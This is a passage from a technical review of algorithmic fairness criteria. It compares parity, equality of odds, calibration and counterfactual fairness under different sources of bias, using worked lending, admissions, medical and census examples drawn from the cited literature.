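The review is less consistent about biased decisions. Just before recommending equality of odds, del Barrio and colleagues write that a fair model will make its predictions "independent of the protected variable", which describes parity. Their printed conditions do lead to equality of odds on Y, but they also make it useless as a criterion, because under X ⊥ A | Y every classifier built from X alone satisfies it, however badly it treats anyone.

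World Three, which satisfies Y* ⊥ A | Y, has a similar problem. A perfect predictor of merit marks 90% of the recorded approvals and 20% of the recorded refusals as positive in both groups, so it passes equality of odds on Y. A classifier that copies the officers' decisions also passes, although the officers approved 82% of deserving applicants in group 1 and only 66% in group 0.

The pairing might result from swapped labels. The abstract of the 2019 paper by Serrurier, Loubes and Pauwels lists the two settings in the opposite order, with bias in the data-generating process first and nuisance variables second. Reordering the models without also reordering the criteria would reverse the recommendations. However, the pairing also makes sense under the assumptions described above.

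### The criteria in Worlds One and Two

The two worlds with identical records show how much the choice matters. The officers refused 200 deserving people in group 0 in World One and made no mistakes in World Two. Each cell lists group 1 first and group 0 second.

| World and classifier | Selected | TPR on Y | FPR on Y | TPR on Y* | FPR on Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: predicts Y* perfectly | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 28.6% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
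| One: copies the record | 50% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Two: copies the record | 50% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Two: selects 40% of each group | 40% / 40% | 80% / 100% | 0% / 14.3% | 80% / 100% | 0% / 14.3% |

In World One, the perfect classifier approves 200 of the 700 people in group 0 whom the record lists as negatives. An auditor who trusts the record would conclude that this classifier is too lenient towards group 0, but would pass the one that copies the officers. Equal opportunity on Y does not distinguish the two classifiers, because both have a true positive rate of 100% in each group.

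In World Two, copying the record is right, and enforcing parity causes mistakes. To select 40% of each group, the lender must refuse 100 deserving people in group 1 and approve 100 undeserving people in group 0, for a total of 200 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. No other common rate reduces that number. At 50%, the lender approves 200 undeserving people in group 0, and at 30%, it refuses 200 deserving people in group 1. Rates outside this range cause more mistakes.

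Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, prove the general limit. Under parity, a classifier's accuracy on the fair outcome, averaged over the two groups, is at most

1 − ½ × |b₁ − b₀|,

where b₁ and b₀ are the fair base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30% the limit is 90%, so 200 mistakes is the minimum.

### One rule behind both criteria

Both criteria follow from a single target, equality of odds on the fair outcome:

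Ŷ ⊥ A | Y*.

People with the same fair outcome should have the same chance of a positive prediction, whichever group they belong to. An auditor usually can't check this directly, but in two cases it implies something they can check in the data they have.

If the recorded outcome is sound, then Y = Y*, and the target is equality of odds on Y, which the auditor can test on the records. This applies to World Two. It also applies when the features are biased, since the outcome in that case is sound by assumption.

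If the fair outcome is independent of group, the target implies parity. The selection rate in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = y, A = a) × P(Y* = y | A = a),

where the sum runs over the values y of the fair outcome. Equality of odds on Y* makes the first factor the same in both groups, and independence of Y* from A does the same for the second. The selection rates must therefore be equal. Unlike the conflict between the two criteria, this result holds for any number of outcome levels.

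The converse is false. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, repeat the well-known objection that a classifier can satisfy parity by making proper predictions for one group and random ones for the other. Suppose a lender in World One approves exactly the 500 deserving people in group 1 and then approves 500 people from group 0 at random. Both selection rates are 50%, but only about 250 of the 500 deserving people in group 0 get loans, along with about 250 undeserving people. In a more extreme case from Yeom and Tschantz, half of each group is deserving, and the classifier satisfies parity even though it is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

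In World One, then, a classifier that fails parity must also fail equality of odds on Y*, but one that passes parity may still be very unfair. The possibilities are:

| | Y* independent of A | Y* depends on A |
|---|---|---|
| Y = Y* | Equality of odds on Y, which implies parity | Equality of odds on Y |
| Y differs from Y* | Parity is necessary but not sufficient | The target needs ground truth, or further assumptions |

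The choice of criterion depends on whether the recorded outcome is sound and whether merit is equally common in both groups. If bias entered through the features, we know whether the outcome is sound. But whether bias entered through the features or through decisions, we still need to find out how merit is distributed.

### Two worldviews

The idea that a fairness criterion rests on an assumption about unseen merit goes back to *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). In its running example, a college might want to admit students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but has only their scores on a grit questionnaire. Friedler et al. place the qualities that ought to count in a "construct space" and the measurements in an "observed space", and formulate two possible beliefs about these spaces.

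Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements nearly preserve the differences between people, so two applicants with similar real ability look similar on paper. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that ought to count, so any large difference between groups on paper comes from the measurement. As evidence that measurement can create such differences, Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students.

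Each belief supports a different way of making decisions. If the measurements are faithful, a college that treats similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly, which is how Friedler and colleagues define fairness. If the groups are equal, a college that gives them the same distribution of decisions avoids discriminating between them, even when the measurements are badly biased.

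Choosing a criterion is hard when both beliefs are false, as when one group really does perform better but the records exaggerate the difference. If a college equalises admissions, it will reject some members of the better-performing group in favour of less able members of the other. If it treats the records as accurate, it will favour the better-performing group by more than its ability warrants. Friedler and colleagues recognise that biased measurement doesn't imply equal groups, and suggest that people often assume equality because they can't observe the construct space. That assumption is a usable default, but evidence about the groups could overturn it.

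In the 2016 version, both beliefs concern features. "We're all equal" is approximately X* ⊥ A, and the published recommendation to use parity when features are biased depends on this assumption. Yeom and Tschantz apply the same beliefs to the outcome and make them exact. "We're all equal" becomes Y* ⊥ A, and "what you see is what you get" becomes Y = Y*. These are the two special cases in which equality of odds on Y* has a consequence an auditor can test.

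### Gaps larger than merit explains

Yeom and Tschantz start from a different idea of what is wrong with a classifier. A difference in selection rates needs a justification, and a difference in fair outcomes can justify one of the same size. A classifier shows *disparity amplification* when its selection gap is larger:

|q₁ − q₀| > |b₁ − b₀|.

They then ask which test fits which worldview. For a good fit, every classifier that passes the test must be free of disparity amplification, and every perfect classifier must pass the test.

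Parity meets the first requirement in any world, because it makes the selection gap zero. It meets the second only if the groups are equally deserving, since otherwise a perfect classifier fails it. Equality of odds on Y meets both if the record is sound. For a yes-or-no outcome, this follows from the earlier formula for the selection gap, because TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. If the record is biased, equality of odds on Y no longer guarantees that both requirements are met. For example, a classifier that copies the record in World One passes equality of odds on Y but has a selection gap of 20 points, although the gap in merit is zero.

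Yeom and Tschantz also use the idea against two rival tests. Predictive parity requires that, among people with the same prediction, the share of positive outcomes be the same in both groups. Suppose a lender in World Two approves 990 of 1,000 people in group 1, of whom 497 deserve it, and 10 of 1,000 people in group 0, of whom 5 do. In each group, about 50% of those approved and 30% of those refused are deserving. The lender satisfies predictive parity, to within rounding, while approving 99% of one group and 1% of the other. They prove that predictive parity allows gaps in approval rates arbitrarily close to 100%, whatever the base rates.

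Strict calibration, where a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance, prevents such a large gap in average scores. But a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. In a version of their example, half of each group is deserving. Everyone in group 0 scores 0.50. In group 1, about 2% score 0, all of them undeserving, and the other 98% score 0.51. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.505 selects 98% of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

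Disparity amplification has weaknesses as a definition of discrimination, several of which Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge. It compares only totals, so it misses a classifier that is right about one group and wrong about the other. It also ignores the direction of the gap. A lender in World Two that approved 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would reverse the real difference and make at least 400 mistakes, yet its gap would be no larger than the gap in merit. Auditors usually can't compute disparity amplification either, because its definition includes Y*. Yeom and Tschantz value it for organising the tests that auditors can compute, and they advise treating a failed test as a reason to investigate the cause.

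Equality of odds on Y* rules out more of these failures. For yes-or-no outcomes, it prevents amplification, by the same formula with Y* in place of Y, and rules out the classifier that is wrong about one whole group. A lender that reverses the real difference also violates the criterion, unless its predictions are worse than chance in both groups.

### Records that are partly right

Few real datasets will fit either worldview exactly. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), an earlier version of the same work, Yeom and Tschantz describe a range of positions between the two. They assume that a fraction α of the recorded gap reflects a real difference in fair outcomes:

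|b₁ − b₀| = α × |p₁ − p₀|, with α between 0 and 1.

The matching test limits the selection gap to α times the recorded gap, where α is 0 in World One, 1 in World Two and 0.7 in World Three. In World One, the test therefore requires parity. In World Two, it is weaker than equality of odds because it restricts only the total selection gap.

Using the wrong value of α has predictable consequences. If an auditor in World Three insists on parity, the classifier must misjudge at least 7% of applicants, or 140 of 2,000. If the auditor assumes the records are sound and uses α = 1, a classifier can pass with a gap of 20 points, even though merit accounts for only 14.

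Yeom and Tschantz suggest choosing α through social research and public dialogue. Counts of recorded outcomes by group can't determine α, since all three worlds have the same counts. The range from 0 to 1 assumes that the records never understate the real gap. Arrest records could understate it if the group that commits an offence more often is also less likely to be arrested for each offence, and α would then be above 1.

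### One pass mark for everyone

A lender can fail equality of odds on Y* even with sound data and a single rule for everyone. In the earlier lending example, 90% of steady earners and 40% of other people repay, and group 1 has twice as many steady earners as group 0. The lender approves everyone with a steady income and nobody else.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 70% | 55% |
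| People approved | 60% | 30% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 77% | 49% |
| Approved among those who would not | 20% | 7% |

Equality of odds fails, and there is also disparity amplification, because the selection gap is twice the repayment gap. Yeom and Tschantz suggest that their test with α = 1 is less likely than equality of odds to rule out an accurate rule with one threshold. Here it would still rule out such a rule, because it allows a selection gap of only 15 points.

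The extra gap comes from turning a probability into a yes or a no. If each applicant's score is their chance of repaying, the average scores are 0.70 and 0.55, a 15-point gap that matches the real difference. Applying the cut-off widens the gap to 30 points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) develops a causal version of this distinction, between the disparity that a prediction inherits from the true outcome and the disparity that the optimisation procedure adds. It argues that the second kind calls for more regulatory oversight.

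The lender could switch to the most informative rule that satisfies equality of odds here. That rule approves about 69% of the steady earners in group 1, and all the steady earners and about 8% of the others in group 0. In both groups, 53% of those who would repay get a loan, and so do 14% of those who would not. But some steady earners in group 1 are refused a loan that they would have got in group 0. Dunkelau and Duong point out that equality of odds usually needs different thresholds for different groups, and that the law may not allow a decision-maker to use group membership this way.

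The case for equality of odds is that, under the single rule, the lender's ignorance mostly harms group 0. About half of the people in group 0 who would repay have no steady income, and the lender refuses all of them. It would do better to look for information that identifies good borrowers among people with irregular incomes, because a perfect predictor always satisfies equality of odds. When a classifier fails this criterion on a trusted outcome, the cause may be bias or features that are less informative about deserving people in one group. An auditor has to find out which before recommending different thresholds.

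### Does past injustice belong in Y*?

As defined so far, Y* includes the effects of history, such as worse schools. Some people think this lets past injustice influence the present too much.

Friedler and colleagues allow for this view with another reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the decision-maker should treat the groups as equal even if they differ, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who argues that people should be held responsible for their choices and effort but not for the circumstances of their birth. For Roemer, much of the disagreement is about when in a person's life society should level the playing field. A college that sees itself as a social equaliser would admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. One that rewards achievement at the time of application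 would accept differences in achievement between those groups, provided it measured them correctly.

Friedler and colleagues treat the factual and the moral reading as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the two readings have different consequences. If the groups are equal, parity doesn't reduce accuracy. If they are unequal because of past injustice, as they might be in World Two, selecting them at equal rates means making at least 200 decisions that don't match people's present merit. Evidence could also refute the factual reading but not the moral one, which is a decision to treat the groups as equal.

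For some uses, present differences matter a great deal whatever caused them. A loan that the borrower can't repay may leave the borrower worse off. Dunkelau and Duong make a related argument about software that predicts which students will need a university's help. They expect more students from disadvantaged groups to need it, because resources are unequal. Ignoring the effects of that injustice would hurt the students who suffered it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students in group 0 and 100 of 1,000 in group 1 are at risk, and the university can help 400. If it selects accurately, it helps every at-risk student. Under parity it helps 200 students from each group, so it leaves out 100 at-risk students in group 0 to help 100 students in group 1 who don't need it.

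Dunkelau and Duong go further and argue that the records are sound even when teachers grade minority students unfairly, because the final average follows arithmetically from the grades. This contradicts their own definition of the construct, which includes the grade a student would have received without discrimination. But a version of their argument works for some decisions. If a university will exclude students with low averages, a student whom teachers have marked down unfairly does need help, so the unfair average is the right outcome to use when deciding whom to help. If the university then used the same average to choose students for a master's programme, it would be repeating the teachers' bias.

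A decision-maker who wants to correct history can sometimes put that aim into the definition of the fair outcome, for instance by asking how an applicant would have performed after equal schooling. Yeom and Tschantz accept this, and allow that amplifying a disparity in favour of an oppressed group may also be fair. They add that some goals, such as adequate representation of a group, don't correspond to any property of an individual, so no choice of Y* can express them. As an example of the legal limits, they cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

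Redefining the outcome also makes it harder to observe. Reviewers can re-examine an old loan application, but nobody can observe how the same pupil would have done after growing up in a better school. Parity would set how many people to select from group 0 without identifying which of them would have done well. This is a serious problem for a lender, whose decision depends on what the applicant can repay now. It is less serious for a school, because its teaching may make up for some of the preparation its pupils missed.

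## What changes when the bias lies in who is in the data?

In the examples so far, everyone had a record, even if the record was wrong. Real datasets leave people out, and who is missing often depends on the protected attribute, the outcome or both. Loftus and colleagues describe police who stop people in the street to look for illegal drugs. Suppose that people of two races carry drugs equally often, and that officers decide whom to stop partly by race and partly by cues they never write down. The graph is

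race → stopped ← unrecorded cues → drugs.

The stop is a collider, and the files cover only people whom officers stopped. Race and drug carrying are therefore dependent in the files, although they are independent on the street. The files could look the same if race did affect drug carrying and the stops depended on neither. An experiment with random stops could distinguish the two cases.

Every recorded outcome in this example is correct, so Y = Y* for everyone on file. The bias lies entirely in who is there.

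### Selection on the outcome

Let D = 1 if a person is in the data, and let N be the neutral features, meaning those that group membership does not affect. We assume for now that the other features add nothing to a prediction of the outcome.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give a medical example of selection on the outcome. People with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, as are people of higher socioeconomic status, and a developer has data only on the people tested. If the disease raises some marker in the blood, the arrows are N ← Y → D ← A. If the feature caused the outcome instead, the arrows would be N → Y → D ← A, and the same independences would hold.

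The only path between N and A runs through Y and D. Restricting the data to D = 1 opens this path because D is a collider, and conditioning on Y closes it again. So among the people in the data, N ⊥ A | Y holds but N ⊥ A generally does not.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people, out of 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Ill people in the data | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy people in the data | 200 | 200 |
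| Raised marker among the ill | 80% | 80% |
| Raised marker among the healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Raised marker in the data | 45% | 33% |
| Raised marker in the whole population | 24% | 24% |

A classifier that flags everyone with a raised marker satisfies equality of odds but not parity on the data. In the whole population, it satisfies both. A developer who enforced parity on the data would have to treat the same marker differently in the two groups, which would create a disparity in the whole population where none existed.

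The condition X ⊥ A | Y, which del Barrio and colleagues associated with biased decisions, therefore fits selection on the outcome, at least for the neutral features. The photographs of wolves on snow were an extreme case of such selection.

### Selection on the features

Suppose a bank has data only on its own customers, and people choose the bank partly according to their finances and partly according to their group. The arrows are Y ← N → D ← A. Conditioning on N closes the path between Y and A, so Y ⊥ A | N holds in the data. Among customers, N depends on A, even after conditioning on Y.

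Suppose half of each group has a steady income, and that in both groups 90% of steady earners and 40% of other people repay. The bank's customers are 400 steady earners and 100 others from group 1, and 200 of each from group 0. Then 80% of customers in group 1 repay and 65% in group 0, although the two populations are identical. If a classifier approves only steady earners, it approves 80% of customers in group 1 and 50% in group 0. Among customers who would repay, it approves 90% in group 1 and 69% in group 0. It therefore fails both parity and equality of odds, but it is calibrated, because in each group 90% of the people it approves and 40% of those it refuses would repay.

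In both examples the classifier treats the groups alike in the population and unlike in the data, so an auditor has to decide which population matters. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) call this the reference population. They argue that it should at least be the population the classifier will be used on, and sometimes a broader one. A firm with a reputation for rejecting women may receive few applications from them, and an audit of its applicant pool could make the firm look fair. The researchers judged that 85% of the 14 benchmark datasets they examined had selection bias.

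### Counterfactual fairness

The group criteria compare different people. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, compares a person with the same person in another group. Let Ŷ(a′) be the prediction someone would have received if their group had been a′. A classifier is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

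for every prediction y, all features x and all groups a and a′.

Computing the right-hand side takes a causal model and three steps. For example, a person in group 0 scores 50 on the test that understates that group's skill by 10 points. We first infer the background facts from the record, here a skill of 60. We then change the group to 1 in the model and leave the skill unchanged. Finally, we compute the resulting recorded score, which is 60. A classifier that uses only recorded scores may treat 50 and 60 differently, so it is not counterfactually fair, but one that uses skill instead is.

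Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not cause, directly or indirectly. In their best-known example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A car insurer that priced by colour alone would overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the regression removes the overcharge, just as group membership let a learner recover the 10 missing points.

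Counterfactual fairness is a broader standard than accuracy about Y*. Suppose prejudiced employers leave members of group 0 without work, and some of them default on loans as a result. The defaults are real and the lender records them correctly, but group membership helped to cause them, so counterfactual fairness forbids predictions that simply reproduce them. Silva, one of the four people who proposed the definition, has since asked whether this helps the applicant when the risk is real. He argues that institutions should carry more of the cost of failure, for example through public funds that share a lender's risk.

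The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant, and ask what it would mean for him to have been White. His parents or grandparents might have been White, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They leave the question open and assume that the analyst has settled on a causal model.

### When a group criterion can stand in for it

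Nobody can observe the same person in two groups, so a way to test counterfactual fairness with ordinary data would be valuable. Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a familiar criterion, and that the source of the bias determines which one.

| Source of bias | Arrows | What holds in the data | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label measurement error | N → Y* → Y ← A | N ⊥ A | Statistical parity |
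| Selection on the outcome | N → Y → D ← A | N ⊥ A given Y | Equality of odds on Y |
| Selection on the features | Y ← N → D ← A | Y ⊥ A given N | Calibration |

Label measurement error is the case of the biased-decision model in which fair outcomes don't depend on group, as in World One. The theorem pairs this case with parity. The argument from equality of odds on Y* also leads to parity, but del Barrio and colleagues recommend a different criterion.

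The proof starts from the fact that a counterfactually fair classifier can depend only on N. Its predictions are therefore independent of A whenever N is, which gives parity, and independent of A given Y whenever N is, which gives equality of odds.

Anthis and Veitch show that Y ⊥ A given N, but the theorem needs calibration, which requires Y ⊥ A given the *prediction*, and the prediction may contain less information than N. Suppose customers fall into three income grades with repayment rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the bank approves the top two. If three quarters of the approved customers in group 1 are in the top grade, but only one quarter in group 0, then 82.5% of approved customers repay in group 1 and 67.5% in group 0. The rule is counterfactually fair because it uses only income, which group does not affect here, but it is not calibrated. A classifier that reported the three repayment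 rates as scores would be calibrated. The result therefore holds for scores that keep everything N reveals about the outcome, but not for every yes-or-no decision.

The equivalence also depends on the link between Y and A being *purely spurious*, which Anthis and Veitch define as Y ⊥ X | N, A. This means that once we know a person's neutral features and group, their other features don't help predict the outcome. The condition fails when group membership affects something that matters for the outcome. Suppose half of each group saves regularly. Employers give steady jobs to 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, whether or not they save, and people repay only if they have savings or a job. A classifier that approves savers is counterfactually fair. But 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 would repay, so it approves 56% of good borrowers in group 1 and 71% in group 0. Among the people it refuses,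 80% in group 1 and 40% in group 0 would have repaid. The classifier therefore satisfies only parity, since it approves half of each group. Anthis and Veitch also assume that A has no causes in common with the features or the outcome, which is doubtful for race, since a child's race is correlated with the family's wealth and neighbourhood.

The last assumption is faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. Inferring counterfactual fairness from the group criterion requires this assumption. Loftus and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. If half of each group has some hidden trait, a classifier that selects people with the trait in group 1 and people without it in group 0 satisfies parity, yet every person would get the opposite prediction if they were in the other group.

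Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature but a risky one about classifiers, because training a classifier to pass parity may produce effects of group membership that cancel out. This matters for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion to use existing tools for enforcing group criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness. When the other assumptions hold, failing the matching criterion is good evidence that a classifier is not counterfactually fair, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the classifier is fair in this sense if the developer trained it to pass.

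### The experiment on census incomes

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from US census records. The experiment was semi-synthetic, meaning that they added simulated parts to real data. To create an unbiased population, they randomly assigned each person to one of two equal groups and changed the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8 in group 1, so that group membership affected a feature. They then made three biased versions of this population, each by applying one kind of bias to members of group 1: measurement error with probability 0.8, selection on the outcome with probability 0.5, or selection on the features with probability 0.8.

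They trained three predictors on each biased version. The naive one used A and X, and the blind one used X alone. The counterfactually fair one took the naive predictor f, ran it on each person as if they belonged to each group in turn, and averaged the results:

P(A = 1) × f(X, 1) + P(A = 0) × f(X, 0).

If the link between Y and A is purely spurious, this average is the same for every group. Accuracies are percentages, first on the biased data and then on the unbiased population.

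| Bias | Naive | Blind | Counterfactually fair | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.83 / 80.31 | 79.56 / 81.14 | 76.95 / 82.04 | 86.74 |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.71 / 85.66 | 86.86 / 86.52 | 86.10 / 86.63 | 86.55 |
| Selection on the features | 86.59 / 87.00 | 65.6 / 86.98 | 86.58 / 86.99 | 86.80 |

(The 65.6 is probably a misprint for something near 86.6, given its neighbours.)

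Under measurement error and selection on the outcome, the ranking of the three predictors reverses between the biased data and the unbiased population, with the counterfactually fair predictor going from worst to best. Under both kinds of selection, it also beats the predictor trained on unbiased data, by 0.08 and 0.19 points, but this is presumably noise. Its 0.11-point lead over the blind predictor under selection on the outcome could also be noise, but its lead of almost a full point over the naive predictor is more convincing. Selection on the features makes no real difference, as expected, because A adds nothing to a prediction once N is known.

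Anthis and Veitch also prove that if the bias comes from selection on the features, the counterfactually fair predictor with the smallest loss on the biased data has the smallest loss of any predictor in the unbiased population. For selection on the outcome, they also require the share of positives to be the same in the biased data and the population. The laboratory example does not meet this requirement, because 43% of the people in the data are ill, compared with 20% of the population.

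The guarantee does not cover measurement error, and here the fair predictor was 4.7 points less accurate than the one trained on unbiased data because its training labels are still wrong. Suppose officers approve all 500 deserving applicants in group 1, only 300 of the 1,500 deserving applicants in group 0, and no undeserving applicants. Only 40% of deserving applicants then have a positive record, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule that ignores group is to refuse everyone, which is counterfactually fair but useless.

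For the fair predictor, the gaps between the groups were:

| Bias | Parity gap | Equality-of-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Under each kind of bias, the counterfactually fair predictor has a gap close to zero on the criterion that the theorem pairs with that bias, and much larger gaps on the other criteria. Anthis and Veitch report figures only for this predictor, so the results support the claim that a counterfactually fair predictor passes the matching test, but don't show whether an unfair one would fail it.

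### Is it just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a causal model adds almost nothing to demographic parity. They prove that counterfactually fair predictions satisfy parity if the background variables behind those predictions are independent of group. For the converse, they take any classifier that satisfies parity and define each person's background variable as its output. A new classifier that returns this variable is counterfactually fair, because changing the person's group in the model does not affect the variable.

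In a reply, Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a fact about the person that would have stayed the same in another group. His counterexample is a feature X that follows a bell curve in each group. The classifier reports how many standard deviations a person is above their own group's average:

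Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

This has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Someone in group 0 who is one standard deviation above average would, on average, have been ρ standard deviations above average in group 1, where ρ is the correlation between a person's values of X in the two groups. The classifier is counterfactually fair if and only if ρ = 1. We cannot learn ρ from any data, because we never observe the same person in both groups.

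Rosenblatt and Witter knew that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem lets the analyst choose the model afterwards. This makes the theorem true but not very informative, because the model is supposed to describe how group membership affects people. Silva is more convincing on this point, and their experiments don't change that. On law-school data and two other datasets, two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. But one of the simple methods rescales each group's predictions to a common average and spread, which is essentially Silva's counterexample. One of the existing algorithms only dropped the protected attribute, which Silva calls the opposite of what the original paper proposed.

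The claim that counterfactual fairness implies parity has more support. Silva accepts it for the simplest causal graph, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for an unconfounded model of the Berkeley case. In these cases, an auditor who finds unequal selection rates can conclude that the decisions were not counterfactually fair.

Selection breaks this implication. The marker classifier in the laboratory example uses only a neutral feature, yet it flags 45% of one group in the data and 33% of the other. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, identify the failed assumption as ignorability. It would mean that the men who applied to law school, had they been born female, would look just like the women who applied. For the 1950s this is absurd, since many of those men would never have gone to college if they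 had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, if ignorability holds in the general population, truly counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy parity only if it also holds among the people selected.

Ignorability provably fails in the Adult dataset when the protected attribute is sex. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. Under ignorability, a woman's chance of selection must be 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man, so it can't exceed 0.475. But the dataset includes everyone in the census sample who meets fixed rules, such as working at least some hours, so a woman who meets them has a chance of 1.

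Most software for counterfactual fairness assumes ignorability. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is fair under such a model always satisfies parity on the data, even if the model is wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter's title therefore accurately describes much of the practice of counterfactual fairness, but not its definition.

### Outcomes that only some people get to have

Lenders see repayment only for the loans they made, and courts see misconduct only by the defendants they released. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. The data include everyone's features, but past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. The graph has arrows from X and A to the decision and from X to Y, and Y is visible only after a positive decision.

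If past decisions used only recorded information, Y is independent of the decision given X and A. Accepted people can then stand in for refused people with the same X and A, as long as the lender accepted some people with every combination of X and A. If a loan officer also reacted to something unrecorded in the interview that bears on repayment, the path decision ← interview → Y stays open, and accepted and refused people with the same X and A may repay at different rates.

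Checking fairness only among accepted people can be misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal opportunity always holds in this group, because everyone in it who would repay has already been accepted. Measuring parity doesn't require outcomes, so selective labels don't affect it.

Without further assumptions, the data barely narrow down the true positive rates. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group 1, of whom 450 repay, and 300 of 1,000 in group 0, of whom 270 repay. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, it is 47% in group 1 and 28% in group 0. The share who would have repaid may differ by group, so the true gap could be anything from 72 points in favour of group 1 to 53 points in favour of group 0.

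An obvious remedy is to train a model on the accepted people and fill in the missing outcomes. For the share of each group that would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

apparent gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀,

where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the model's average error on the people refused. Suppose the groups are equally likely to repay, the lender refuses 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, and the model underestimates refused people by 10 points in both. The completed data will show group 1 ahead by 4 points. An equal error produces an unequal result, because more of group 0's outcomes are guesses.

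Retraining doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only people who turn out to be positives, so each round of data confirms the model and pushes its parameter to the largest value allowed. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that accepts some uncertain applicants to learn about them. In partly simulated environments, it performed nearly as well as a decision-maker that could see every outcome.

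Some conclusions are possible even when nobody knows how the past decisions were made. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the error rate and fairness by parity. They ask whether the current algorithm could be improved under every possible way of filling in the missing outcomes. If so, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. This could matter in American employment law, under which a selection procedure may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. Liu and colleagues have not yet published applications to real data.

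Researchers can learn about the missing outcomes from courts that assign judges to cases almost at random, because some judges are much more lenient than others. If a judge released everyone, we could observe the misconduct rate of all defendants. No judge does this, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extrapolate from the most lenient bail judges in New York City. They estimate that a conventional algorithm gives Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Equality of odds forbids this kind of gap, which is measured here on all defendants, not only those released.

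The method removes the gap by subtracting from each input, such as prior felony convictions, the part associated with race among people with the same misconduct potential. The new scores also have a 12.1% lower mean squared error, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes. The adjustment uses race explicitly, which may expose it to a different kind of discrimination claim.

The result depends on extrapolating to a hypothetical judge. Using lenient judges also can't fix how misconduct is measured. Misconduct here includes re-arrest, so even complete records would partly measure whom the police chose to arrest.

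## Can the data show which mechanism is at work?

World One and World Two produce the same files, with 500 approvals among 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 300 among 1,000 in group 0. So would a World Four in which 1,400 people in group 0 applied, half of them deserving, and the lender judged every case correctly but lost the files of 400 deserving applicants. That would leave 300 approvals and 700 refusals. The lender should correct its labels in World One, trust them in World Two and look for the missing people in World Four, so it matters whether anything else in the records can distinguish the three.

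### Two scenarios with one distribution

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equality of odds and described what it cannot detect. They call a test *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the prediction or score. Parity, equality of odds and calibration are all oblivious. They constructed two scenarios that no oblivious test can distinguish. In both, the groups are equally large, and group and outcome take the values −1 and 1.

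In Scenario I, group affects the outcome directly, and a feature X₂, such as a driving record, reflects the outcome with some random error:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), and X₂ = Y + error.

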